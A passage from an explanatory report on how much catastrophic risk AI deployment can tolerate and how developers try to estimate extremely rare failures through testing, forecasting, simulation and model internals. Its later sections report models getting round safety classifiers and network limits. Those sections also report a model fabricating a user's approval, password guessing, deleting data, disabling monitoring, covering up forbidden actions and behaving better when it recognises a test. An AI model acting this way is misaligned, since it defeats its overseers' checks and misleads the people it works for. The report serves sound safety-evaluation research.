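| Industrial safety functions, strictest level | Failure to work when needed | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Demand |

The American reactor goal, which dates from 1986, applies to each reactor separately. A country with a hundred reactors that each exactly met it would therefore have about a 0.1% chance of a large release in ten years. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, use the goal as a model for a new limit. They suggest that countries that put AI into their nuclear command systems should keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million per year.

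Under the two British limits, operators may not run a plant whose risk is above the upper limit, and regulators regard risk below the lower one as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

NASA's limit is by far the loosest. It appears in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The essay puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. Astronauts knowingly accept the danger, and there are few missions. For comparison, the engineer estimates that the largest single risk a well-run American refinery routinely accepts is very roughly a one-in-10,000 chance per year of one death.

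The last row of the table comes from *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). It is a conditional rate, the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed.

People who write about AI risk often cite a stricter figure from the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. In the version that MIRI repeats, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of this was higher than three in a million.

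The evidence for this story is thin. MIRI's essay takes it from online material for a 2025 book on AI risk, and the quoted passage cites no document from the time. The three-in-a-million figure seems to go back to a magazine interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, fourteen years after the first test. In a report dated 1946, a year after the test, the physicists concluded that ignition was very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable" (quoted in Häggström). The figure is probably better treated as a later recollection than as a standard the project applied.

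### How many episodes people run

The Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) says ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, up from a billion 60 days earlier. OpenAI didn't say how many messages they sent. The latest company total seems to be from August 2025, when Samaa TV reported more than three billion messages a day and about 700 million weekly users.

That was a little over four messages a day per weekly user. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send about five billion messages a day, or 1.9 trillion a year. The true number may be higher, because ChatGPT users send about 50% more messages a day six months after they sign up, according to OpenAI, as reported in Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI har bikket én milliard brukere*. If that increase applied to everyone, the total would be about 2.8 trillion a year.

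If we count each conversation as one episode and guess that the average conversation has five user messages, these totals come to roughly 400 to 600 billion episodes a year. Other providers add to this. Google's Gemini app, for example, had 650 million monthly users in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025). A trillion episodes a year is therefore a reasonable round number for the large providers together, though it could be several times too high or too low.

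Agents matter more for catastrophic risk because they can act on other computer systems, but the data on their use is worse. ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users* reports that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, more than tripled in early 2026. Each user may start one task or hundreds, and the large providers don't seem to publish the number of agent runs. As an illustration, if ten million people each started four tasks a day on 250 days of the year, they would start 10 billion tasks that year.

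Use is also growing quickly. If ChatGPT keeps adding 100 million weekly users every 30 days, it will have about twice as many in a year. A developer who divides the budget by last year's episodes will set the limit too loosely, so the developer needs to forecast the number of episodes and redo the calculation when the forecast turns out wrong.

### Limits for two levels of catastrophe

The table below applies the method to both a bounded disaster and an unrecoverable loss. All the budgets are illustrations.

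| Level | Yearly budget | Limit per episode with 10 billion agent tasks | Limit per episode with a trillion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded disaster | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10^12 | 1 in 10^14 |
| Bounded disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^14 | 1 in 10^16 |
| Unrecoverable loss | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^16 | 1 in 10^18 |
| Unrecoverable loss | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10^19 | 1 in 10^21 |

Even the first row, which accepts one bounded disaster per century on average, requires fewer than one catastrophic defection in a trillion agent tasks.

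Existing standards offer little help in choosing among these budgets because they vary so widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulatory limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable frequency varies by a factor of 100,000, from one in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in 100 billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

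Tolerating a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year would be lax by the standards of other industries. Each person on Earth would have a one-in-a-million annual chance of dying this way, which is about the limit that many regulators set for an individual's risk from an industrial site. But regulators also limit accidents that kill many people at once, and the more people an accident would kill, the lower the probability they allow. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. The British limit above, one in a million for 1,000 deaths, allows a thousandth of an expected death per year. Holding extinction to the same number of expected deaths would give a limit of one in eight trillion per year, or about one in 10^25 per episode.

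Nobody designed these standards for extinction. A probability that small also has little practical meaning, because any argument that the risk is so low would be far more likely to contain a mistake than the event would be to happen.

### When only some episodes are dangerous

The per-episode limit looks less hopeless once it is split into the factors that make up p. In most episodes, such as a conversation about a recipe, the system has no way to cause a catastrophe. If only a share f of episodes offers an opportunity, the highest tolerable chance of catastrophe per opportunity is

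B / (N × f)

With a trillion episodes and a yearly budget of one in a million, this gives:

| Share of episodes with an opportunity | Opportunities per year | Limit per opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 trillion | 1 in 10^18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 in 10^12 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

The limit on p is still one in 10^18 in every row, but the rows differ in how reliably the system must behave when it has a chance to do serious harm. Security and backups relax this requirement further. Suppose there are a million opportunities a year, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and one success in ten does irreversible harm. The system can then attempt catastrophic harm in at most one opportunity in 100 million. This limit is still a thousand times stricter than the best failure rate in the top class of industrial safety functions.

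Developers can lower f by giving fewer agents access to dangerous systems, but they can't treat it as a constant, because customers decide what access to give their agents. A capable model may also find an opportunity nobody knew about, such as a forgotten password. If it does, an estimate of f based on intended access will be too low.

The choice of unit is also why developers can't simply borrow the Walske criteria for nuclear weapons, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of accidental detonation per weapon lifetime in normal conditions. For an illustrative stockpile of 10,000 weapons, that is a total risk of one in 100,000. But AI has no clear equivalent of a weapon. If each episode counts as a weapon, a trillion episodes would produce about a thousand catastrophes. If a whole model counts as one weapon and runs those trillion episodes in a year of use, the limit is one in 10^21 per episode,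 which is a trillion times stricter.

### The dispute over numerical limits

No large AI developer appears to publish a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In late 2025, a MIRI engineer knew of no major developer that had published even an estimate of the risk remaining after its safety measures. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview gave no number either.

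The main laws don't set a tolerable failure rate. California's SB 53 gives numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm but no limit on its probability. The European Union's AI Act requires safety measures in proportion to the severity and probability of the risks. Its best-known threshold, 10^25 calculations, applies to the amount of computation used to train a model.

Developers instead mostly publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before they add safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the agreement let them define these by capability. Koessler and colleagues object that developers then tend to consider whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but not how likely it is to do so.

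They see several advantages in an explicit limit on risk. It concerns harm to society directly, and it lets a company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, on one scale. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues worry mainly that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, because there is little data on past incidents and people understand poorly why AI systems fail. A strict limit also rewards companies for producing low estimates. The early fault trees for nuclear weapons show how easily engineers can produce such estimates even without bad intentions. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and letting the limits inform decisions but not determine them.

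Rough estimates may be good enough for some decisions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) adapts a method from the nuclear and space industries, in which assessors trace the paths from a hazard to a harm and estimate the probability of each. The assessors estimate in bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no failure records from which to calculate exact rates. The paper also warns that an AI system can find ways to fail that its assessors didn't identify. Assessors can use bands to show that a system misses a limit by a factor of a thousand, but not that it meets a limit of one in 10^18.

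MIRI's engineer thinks the gap between the estimated risk from AI and Compton's figure is so large that precision hardly matters. The essay compares a 5–10% chance of human extinction, from a 2023 survey of AI experts, with Compton's three in a million, a difference of about four orders of magnitude. The engineer argues that a risk this high would immediately stop work in a mature industry. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, since the survey covered a whole field rather than one project in one year. The survey also measures opinions, and Compton's figure is doubtful. Even if the experts' estimate were a hundred times too high, the corrected risk would still be more than a hundred times Compton's figure.

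Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the main problem is who chooses the limit. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and society's representatives should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and use an arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify weaker standards than those for other critical systems. They also criticise claims that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the phrase or given a probability.

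This criticism is convincing about missing numbers and conflicts of interest, but it simplifies the history. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure came from regulators' rough guesses rather than a public debate, although those regulators didn't have the conflict of interest that comes from selling aircraft.

They would also reject a single rate for a general-purpose model. In their view, engineers can judge safety only for a particular use in a particular setting, just as regulators certify a particular aircraft design and not flying in general. A per-episode rate averaged over all uses does hide large differences in risk, such as those between an agent that controls a power grid and a chatbot that corrects homework. Separate limits for each kind of deployment would answer much of this objection. A total budget is still necessary, because many deployments that each meet their own limit can add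 up to a large risk.

Häggström thinks the people who bear the risk should have a say in it. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping over an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas a company that releases a model which might kill everyone has asked almost nobody. Häggström wants democratic consent from an informed public rather than a veto for each person, which would stop nearly all large projects. He also thinks developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small.

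The main reply is that refusing a risk can also cause harm. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development leads to extinction. Aaronson reasons that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. On this view, a limit of one in a million could lead to more deaths than it prevents if it delays cures for diseases or protection from other disasters.

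Koessler and colleagues agree that larger benefits can justify a looser limit, but show that it is hard to decide how much looser. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of acceptable risk to benefit, in which benefit was measured by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

Even Aaronson's figure of 2% would be demanding for a system in mass use. Spread over ten years at a trillion episodes a year, it comes to two in 10^15 per episode. The only benefits that could justify the risk are those people would lose by waiting. If a safer system could deliver the same cures later, only the harm done by the delay counts in favor of deploying now. Much of what people now use AI for, such as help with writing, doesn't require access to anything dangerous, so they could keep those benefits under a very strict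 limit on uses that do.

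## Estimating a failure rate too small to see in tests

Even the loosest limit in the previous section, which accepts one bounded disaster per century, allows only about one catastrophic defection per trillion agent tasks. Developers test a new model on thousands or perhaps millions of episodes before release, so they have to extrapolate to estimate the rates of rarer failures. The available methods differ mainly in what they extrapolate from.

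### The rule of three

Suppose a system completes n test episodes without a failure. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3, so with 95% confidence

p < 3 / n

If a system has no failures in n independent test episodes, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A developer therefore needs about three billion episodes without a failure to show, at that confidence level, that a system fails less than once in a billion episodes. A single failure in the n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

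At 95% confidence, up to one bound in twenty may be wrong, which is far too often when the acceptable risk is one in a million. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many episodes.

The planned amount of use matters much more. A developer who divides a risk budget B among N episodes has to show that p is below B/N, which takes 3N/B test episodes without a failure, or 3/B times the planned use. For a yearly budget of 1 in 100, the developer needs as many test episodes as there would be in 300 years of deployment. For a budget of one in a million, that rises to three million years. A smaller deployment has a looser limit per episode, but the ratio of test episodes to planned episodes stays the same.

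Some of these sample sizes are feasible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, and a random sample of that size with no failures would put the rate below one in 160 million. But three trillion agent tasks would cost $3 trillion at an illustrative dollar each.

Every episode also has to be checked for failures, and at this scale the checker is usually another model. If it detects only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 episodes, people have to review 300,000 false alarms over three billion episodes.

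### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers faced this problem when they began letting computers fly aircraft. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer fails about once in ten billion hours, so even 10,000 copies running at the same time would take 114 years, on average, to produce the first failure. Engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait would be over 100,000 years.

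Some engineers hoped to save time by extrapolating from the bugs they fixed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on about one in 1,300 after the sixth. The failure rate fell roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli extended the line to the required rate and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. The 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

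AI developers who search for failures and train them away face the same difficulty. Each round removes the failures that are easiest to find, so the remaining ones take longer to find.

Systems that receive inputs rarely in real use but run quickly in a test are an exception to this calculation. If a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Language models have some of this advantage because a developer can run millions of copies at once on ordinary data-centre hardware. But their users also run millions of copies, so the acceptable failure rate per episode is lower.

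Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a clean record implies about the future. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after n clean episodes the chance that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is about one half, so a system with ten million clean test episodes would have an even chance of getting through another ten million without a failure, but only a 0.1% chance of getting through ten billion. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

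### What earlier evidence can add

A developer has some idea of the failure rate before testing, because it knows how earlier models behaved and how it trained the new one. It can combine that knowledge with test results using Bayes' rule. The example below starts with three equally likely rates and updates their probabilities after ten million test episodes with no defections.

| Possible rate | Probability before tests | Chance of ten million clean episodes | Probability after tests |
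|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 33.3% | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| 1 in a billion | 33.3% | 99.0% | 49.7% |
| 1 in a trillion | 33.3% | 99.999% | 50.2% |

The tests nearly rule out the highest rate but barely distinguish the other two. Over a deployment of ten billion tasks, the higher of those two makes catastrophe almost certain, while the lower gives a 1% chance of it. Which of the two the developer considers more likely depends almost entirely on what it believed before the tests.

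So the earlier evidence has to be very strong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, details of the models' training, and the results of their alignment tests. It treats none of these as decisive alone, and rates two of them as making such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

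Suppose that "very unlikely" means 1%, and that a model with this problem would cause a catastrophe in one task in a billion. Ten billion tasks then carry a total risk of about 1%, even if a model without the problem is perfectly safe. That would use up the loosest yearly budget. To stay within a budget of one in a million, a developer would have to be 99.9999% sure of its argument, and few arguments about a new technology justify that much confidence.

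### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. It uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response sampled from the model for a fixed query shows a given behaviour.

The failure rate is easy to measure for some behaviours. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to do so. A model that refuses a query on almost every attempt may still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying.

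A larger deployment will include more unusual queries, and some of them will have higher elicitation probabilities than any query in the test. To forecast how high, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads very small probabilities out along a usable scale. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the share of queries that exceed a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. If ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

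log(1/n) = a × ψ(n) + b

This is a straight line, and the researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score corresponds to a share of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest to 1 in 100. Solving for the score at a share of 1 in n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the score back to a probability.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is one in 10,000, and the tenth-highest is one in a million. Using only these two points, to keep the arithmetic short, gives a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.

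| Number of queries | Score | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. Yet according to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that makes the model misbehave about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the highest measured probability. If that had been about 1 in 30,000, the last row would be 1 in 340. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

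Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, then compared forecasts made from small samples with the results in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

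Over all combinations of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least three and a half orders of magnitude. The method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest.

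A second experiment tested behavior closer to defection. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often a set of instructions would make the model prefer the bad answer, using only samples in which no set had done so. The forecasts were off by a factor of about ten on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

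The larger samples were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. Jones and colleagues think the line could extend to a billion. It might, but the ten highest scores would contain no information about a kind of situation that occurs once in ten million queries and is missing from the test.

Catastrophic defection is also harder to score than a harmful sentence. An agent could cause a catastrophe through many different sequences of actions, so researchers can't just calculate the probability of one fixed text. They have to run each query many times and count failures. If none of the runs fails, the measured probability is zero and the score is undefined, so researchers can only use the rule of three to bound the failure rate.

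### Replaying real conversations

Test queries often differ from what users write. OpenAI has tried to fix this by replaying real conversations with a new model before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying information. They cut each one off after a user message, let the new model write the next reply, and have another model check that reply for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release.

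OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying about tool use, before looking at the real rates. The paper reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5 across several models.

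The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product, and estimate that without those differences no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The error occurred despite a large sample, and for a behavior far more common than the failures considered here.

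Overall, the simulation also did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption on only 11 of the 20 behaviours, but among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate on 8. The method is therefore more useful for detecting changes in a new model's behaviour than for measuring behaviours that stay the same.

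Sample size limits how rare a failure this method can measure. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and a single case would give a very rough estimate of the rate. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for this, but they haven't yet done so.

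The main study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

In a separate experiment with 120,000 tasks from OpenAI staff, the researchers used another model to imitate the responses of outside systems. They gave it the original record of the task and a copy of the code as it stood at the time. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. This is encouraging for simulating ordinary agent work, but 120,000 tasks are far too few to reveal a one-in-a-billion failure.

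### Estimating catastrophe from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Its proposal assumes a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For a model M and inputs x from some distribution D, the goal is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1)

from the structure of M and C. Suppose the detector flags an action only when it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and researchers find the internal feature of the model responsible for each. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. No amount of sampling could measure a rate that low.

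This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features are independent. Suppose instead that the first feature is active on one input in 100, and each later feature is active half the time when all the earlier ones are. The probability that all of them are active is then about one in 50 million, which is 32 orders of magnitude higher than under independence. Each feature examined alone might look the same in both cases.

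One version of the method works through the model's calculations layer by layer. Researchers treat the values in the first layer as if they followed a many-dimensional bell curve, described by the values' averages and how they vary together. They calculate the bell curve that best fits the next layer, then repeat this through to the detector's output. The true values stop following a bell curve after the first nonlinear step, so errors can build up.

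A second version describes each layer as a sum of independent features. It chooses features that explain the model's typical behaviour, so it may leave out one that matters only in a disaster. The center's example is a feature for lethality, which would be almost no help in predicting ordinary answers.

The center argues that such estimates could help even against a model that pretends to be safe during testing. The model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its chance of behaving catastrophically in tests would be tiny but much higher than an honest model's, and even a rough estimate could reveal the difference. But nobody yet knows how to build the detector, and in experiments the center's methods have not outperformed an older technique called importance sampling.

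Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare behaviour by making the behaviour more common and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model uses a certain insult in one reply in a million. Researchers change its instructions or train it further until the insult appears in one reply in ten. They weight each reply containing the insult by the original model's probability of writing that reply, divided by the altered model's probability. They then estimate the original rate by averaging the weights over all the altered model's replies, counting those without the insult as zero. This can take a few hundred replies instead of millions.

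This works only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If it never produces some forms of the behaviour, the estimate will be too low. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well existing methods avoid this. They generated a billion replies from a small language model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and used simple text searches to find behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese. This gave them 21 tasks with known rates from one in ten to one in 100,000, and a set of genuine examples for each.

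They then compared ways of building an altered model that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its replies, checking whether it covered the range of genuine examples and whether its examples were realistic. None of the methods was faithful while using few resources. Writing special instructions took few resources, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 replies. Results from training the model on genuine examples kept improving with more data and caught up after about a million.

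In one comparison, an altered model built by choosing the best instructions gave typical genuine examples of the behaviour a probability about 80 billion times too low. Training on genuine examples reduced this to a factor of about 20, but took 3.7 million replies. That training also requires finding examples first, which takes about 100,000 replies per example if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies, and about a trillion if it occurs once in a trillion. Xun and colleagues chose the easiest version of the problem, with short replies to fixed prompts. Catastrophic defection by an agent would be much rarer and much harder to recognise.

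### The distance to the budgets

The table compares the smallest rates in these studies with two of the limits from the previous section. The limit of one in 10^12 allows one bounded disaster per century at ten billion agent tasks a year. The limit of one in 10^18 allows a one-in-a-million chance of an unrecoverable loss each year at a trillion episodes a year.

| Evidence | Smallest rate | Gap to 1 in 10^12 | Gap to 1 in 10^18 |
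|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 1 in 200,000 messages | 7 orders of magnitude | 13 orders of magnitude |
| PosteriorBench | 1 in 100,000 replies | 7 | 13 |
| Forecasts by Jones and colleagues | 1 in 90,000 queries | 7 | 13 |
| Clean random sample of 481 million episodes (hypothetical) | 1 in 160 million | 4 | 10 |

The real gap for agents is probably wider, because one task can contain hundreds of messages. A developer could narrow it by applying the forecasting method to a sample of a million queries. If the forecasts stayed accurate for a thousand times as many queries, as in the original tests, the developer could estimate failure rates down to one in a billion. That is still a thousand times the looser limit and a billion times the stricter one.

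Testing a conditional rate is more promising. In the previous section's example, the system has a million opportunities a year and one attempt in 10,000 does irreversible harm. Keeping the yearly risk of irreversible harm to 1 in 100 then requires that the system attempt harm in at most one opportunity in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without an attempt would support that limit, and a large developer could easily run that many. Keeping the yearly risk to one in a million would require 300 million such tests.

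Staging dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to arise reduces the number of tests needed. This reduction also depends on the estimate that only a small fraction of attempts do irreversible harm, which would be far too low for a system that chooses when to defect. The staged opportunities must also resemble the real ones, including from the model's point of view.

### When tests differ from real use

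All these calculations assume that test episodes come from the same population as real ones, but real episodes change as users give models new tools and new kinds of work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour among the limits of its risk assessment.

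A small difference between the tests and real use can matter a great deal. Suppose one real episode in a million involves a situation that no test covered, and the model defects catastrophically in 1% of those. Whatever the tests found, the overall rate is then at least one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times the looser limit in the table.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

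Models can consider that they may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic looked for signs of such action in the same model's internal activity during the company's own behavioural tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company found awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

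There is some evidence that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness, and less when researchers increased it. If a model suspected a test in 96% of test runs and always behaved well when it did, only the other 4% would provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of 75/n instead of 3/n.

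A 25-fold correction probably doesn't apply equally to every kind of test, which makes it harder to manage. The most important tests are the hardest to disguise. Williams and colleagues asked a copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but more than 99.9% of transcripts from tests for scheming. Replayed conversations are hard to distinguish from real use because they come from real users, but few users give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe. Developers have to invent those situations, and models can usually identify them as tests.

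Looking inside the model might help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside testers now need access to a model's internals to test for deception. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and OpenAI's simulation relies on it to detect some kinds of misbehaviour. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

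If a model deliberately defected only on the rare occasions when it expected to succeed, it could pass any number of behavioural tests and be no less likely to defect in real use.

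## Misbehaviour rates reported from real use, and the 2026 break-ins

Records of real use avoid one weakness of tests, which is that someone has to invent the situations. AI companies run automated monitors over records of their own staff using new models, and publish some of the findings. No company has reported a catastrophic defection. Companies do report milder defections, such as getting round a security check, at rates that look very low, though the rates depend on which incidents a company counts and what total it divides them by.

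### What developers report

The figures below come from four system cards. Anthropic wrote three of them, for Claude Mythos Preview, for Claude Opus 5 (2026), and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026). The fourth is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two sets of safeguards.

| Model | Behaviour | Rate | Unit | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
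| Claude Mythos Preview, early versions | Clear cover-ups of forbidden actions | Under 1 in a million | Coding transcript | Serious, with no clear case in the final version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Getting round restrictions | Under 1 in 10,000 | Completion | Unsubtle and often ineffective |
| Claude Opus 5 | Getting round safety classifiers or network limits | Under 1 in 10,000 | Completion | Aimed at finishing the user's task |
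| Claude Fable 5.1 | Getting round safety classifiers or faulty checks | Under 1 in 10,000 | Completion | Aimed at finishing the user's task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Planning to start other agents with permission checks off | Under 1 in 100,000 | Completion | Aimed at finishing the user's task |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Severity 3 flags | 73 in 54,218 (1 in 743) | Simulated coding task | A reasonable user would strongly object |
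| GPT-6 Astra | Severity 3 flags | 34 in 54,218 (1 in 1,595) | Simulated coding task | A reasonable user would strongly object |
| Both GPT models | Severity 4 flags | None in 54,218 | Simulated coding task | Part of a broader misaligned plan |

The rates don't show how strange some of the individual cases were. When Fable 5.1 once needed a user's explicit approval to delete something, it supplied a quotation the user had never written. An early version of Opus 5 tried common passwords after a service accidentally logged it out. Anthropic's monitors found no overtly malicious behaviour or long-running deception in either model.

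OpenAI's figures come from deployment simulation on its own staff's past coding tasks. Severity 3 includes deleting stored data without asking and switching off a monitoring system. There were no severity 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of flagged behaviour at that level.

Nobody can rank the two companies' models from this table. Anthropic counts completions, and if a task takes 200 of them, as in the earlier illustration, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 could mean misbehaviour in nearly one task in 50. OpenAI counts tasks but examined only the last turn of each. The companies also use different monitors and different thresholds for what counts as serious.

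Anthropic's figures can't show progress from one model to the next either, because "under 1 in 10,000" is an upper bound. Three models could all meet it while their actual rates differ by a factor of a hundred. Anthropic judges that Opus 5 gets round restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 did, and that Fable 5.1 probably does so less often.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Astra received 53% fewer severity 3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also received minor flags on fewer tasks (13.6%, compared with 19.5% for Sol), although it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. OpenAI concludes that Astra is the better-aligned model, but critics are unconvinced.

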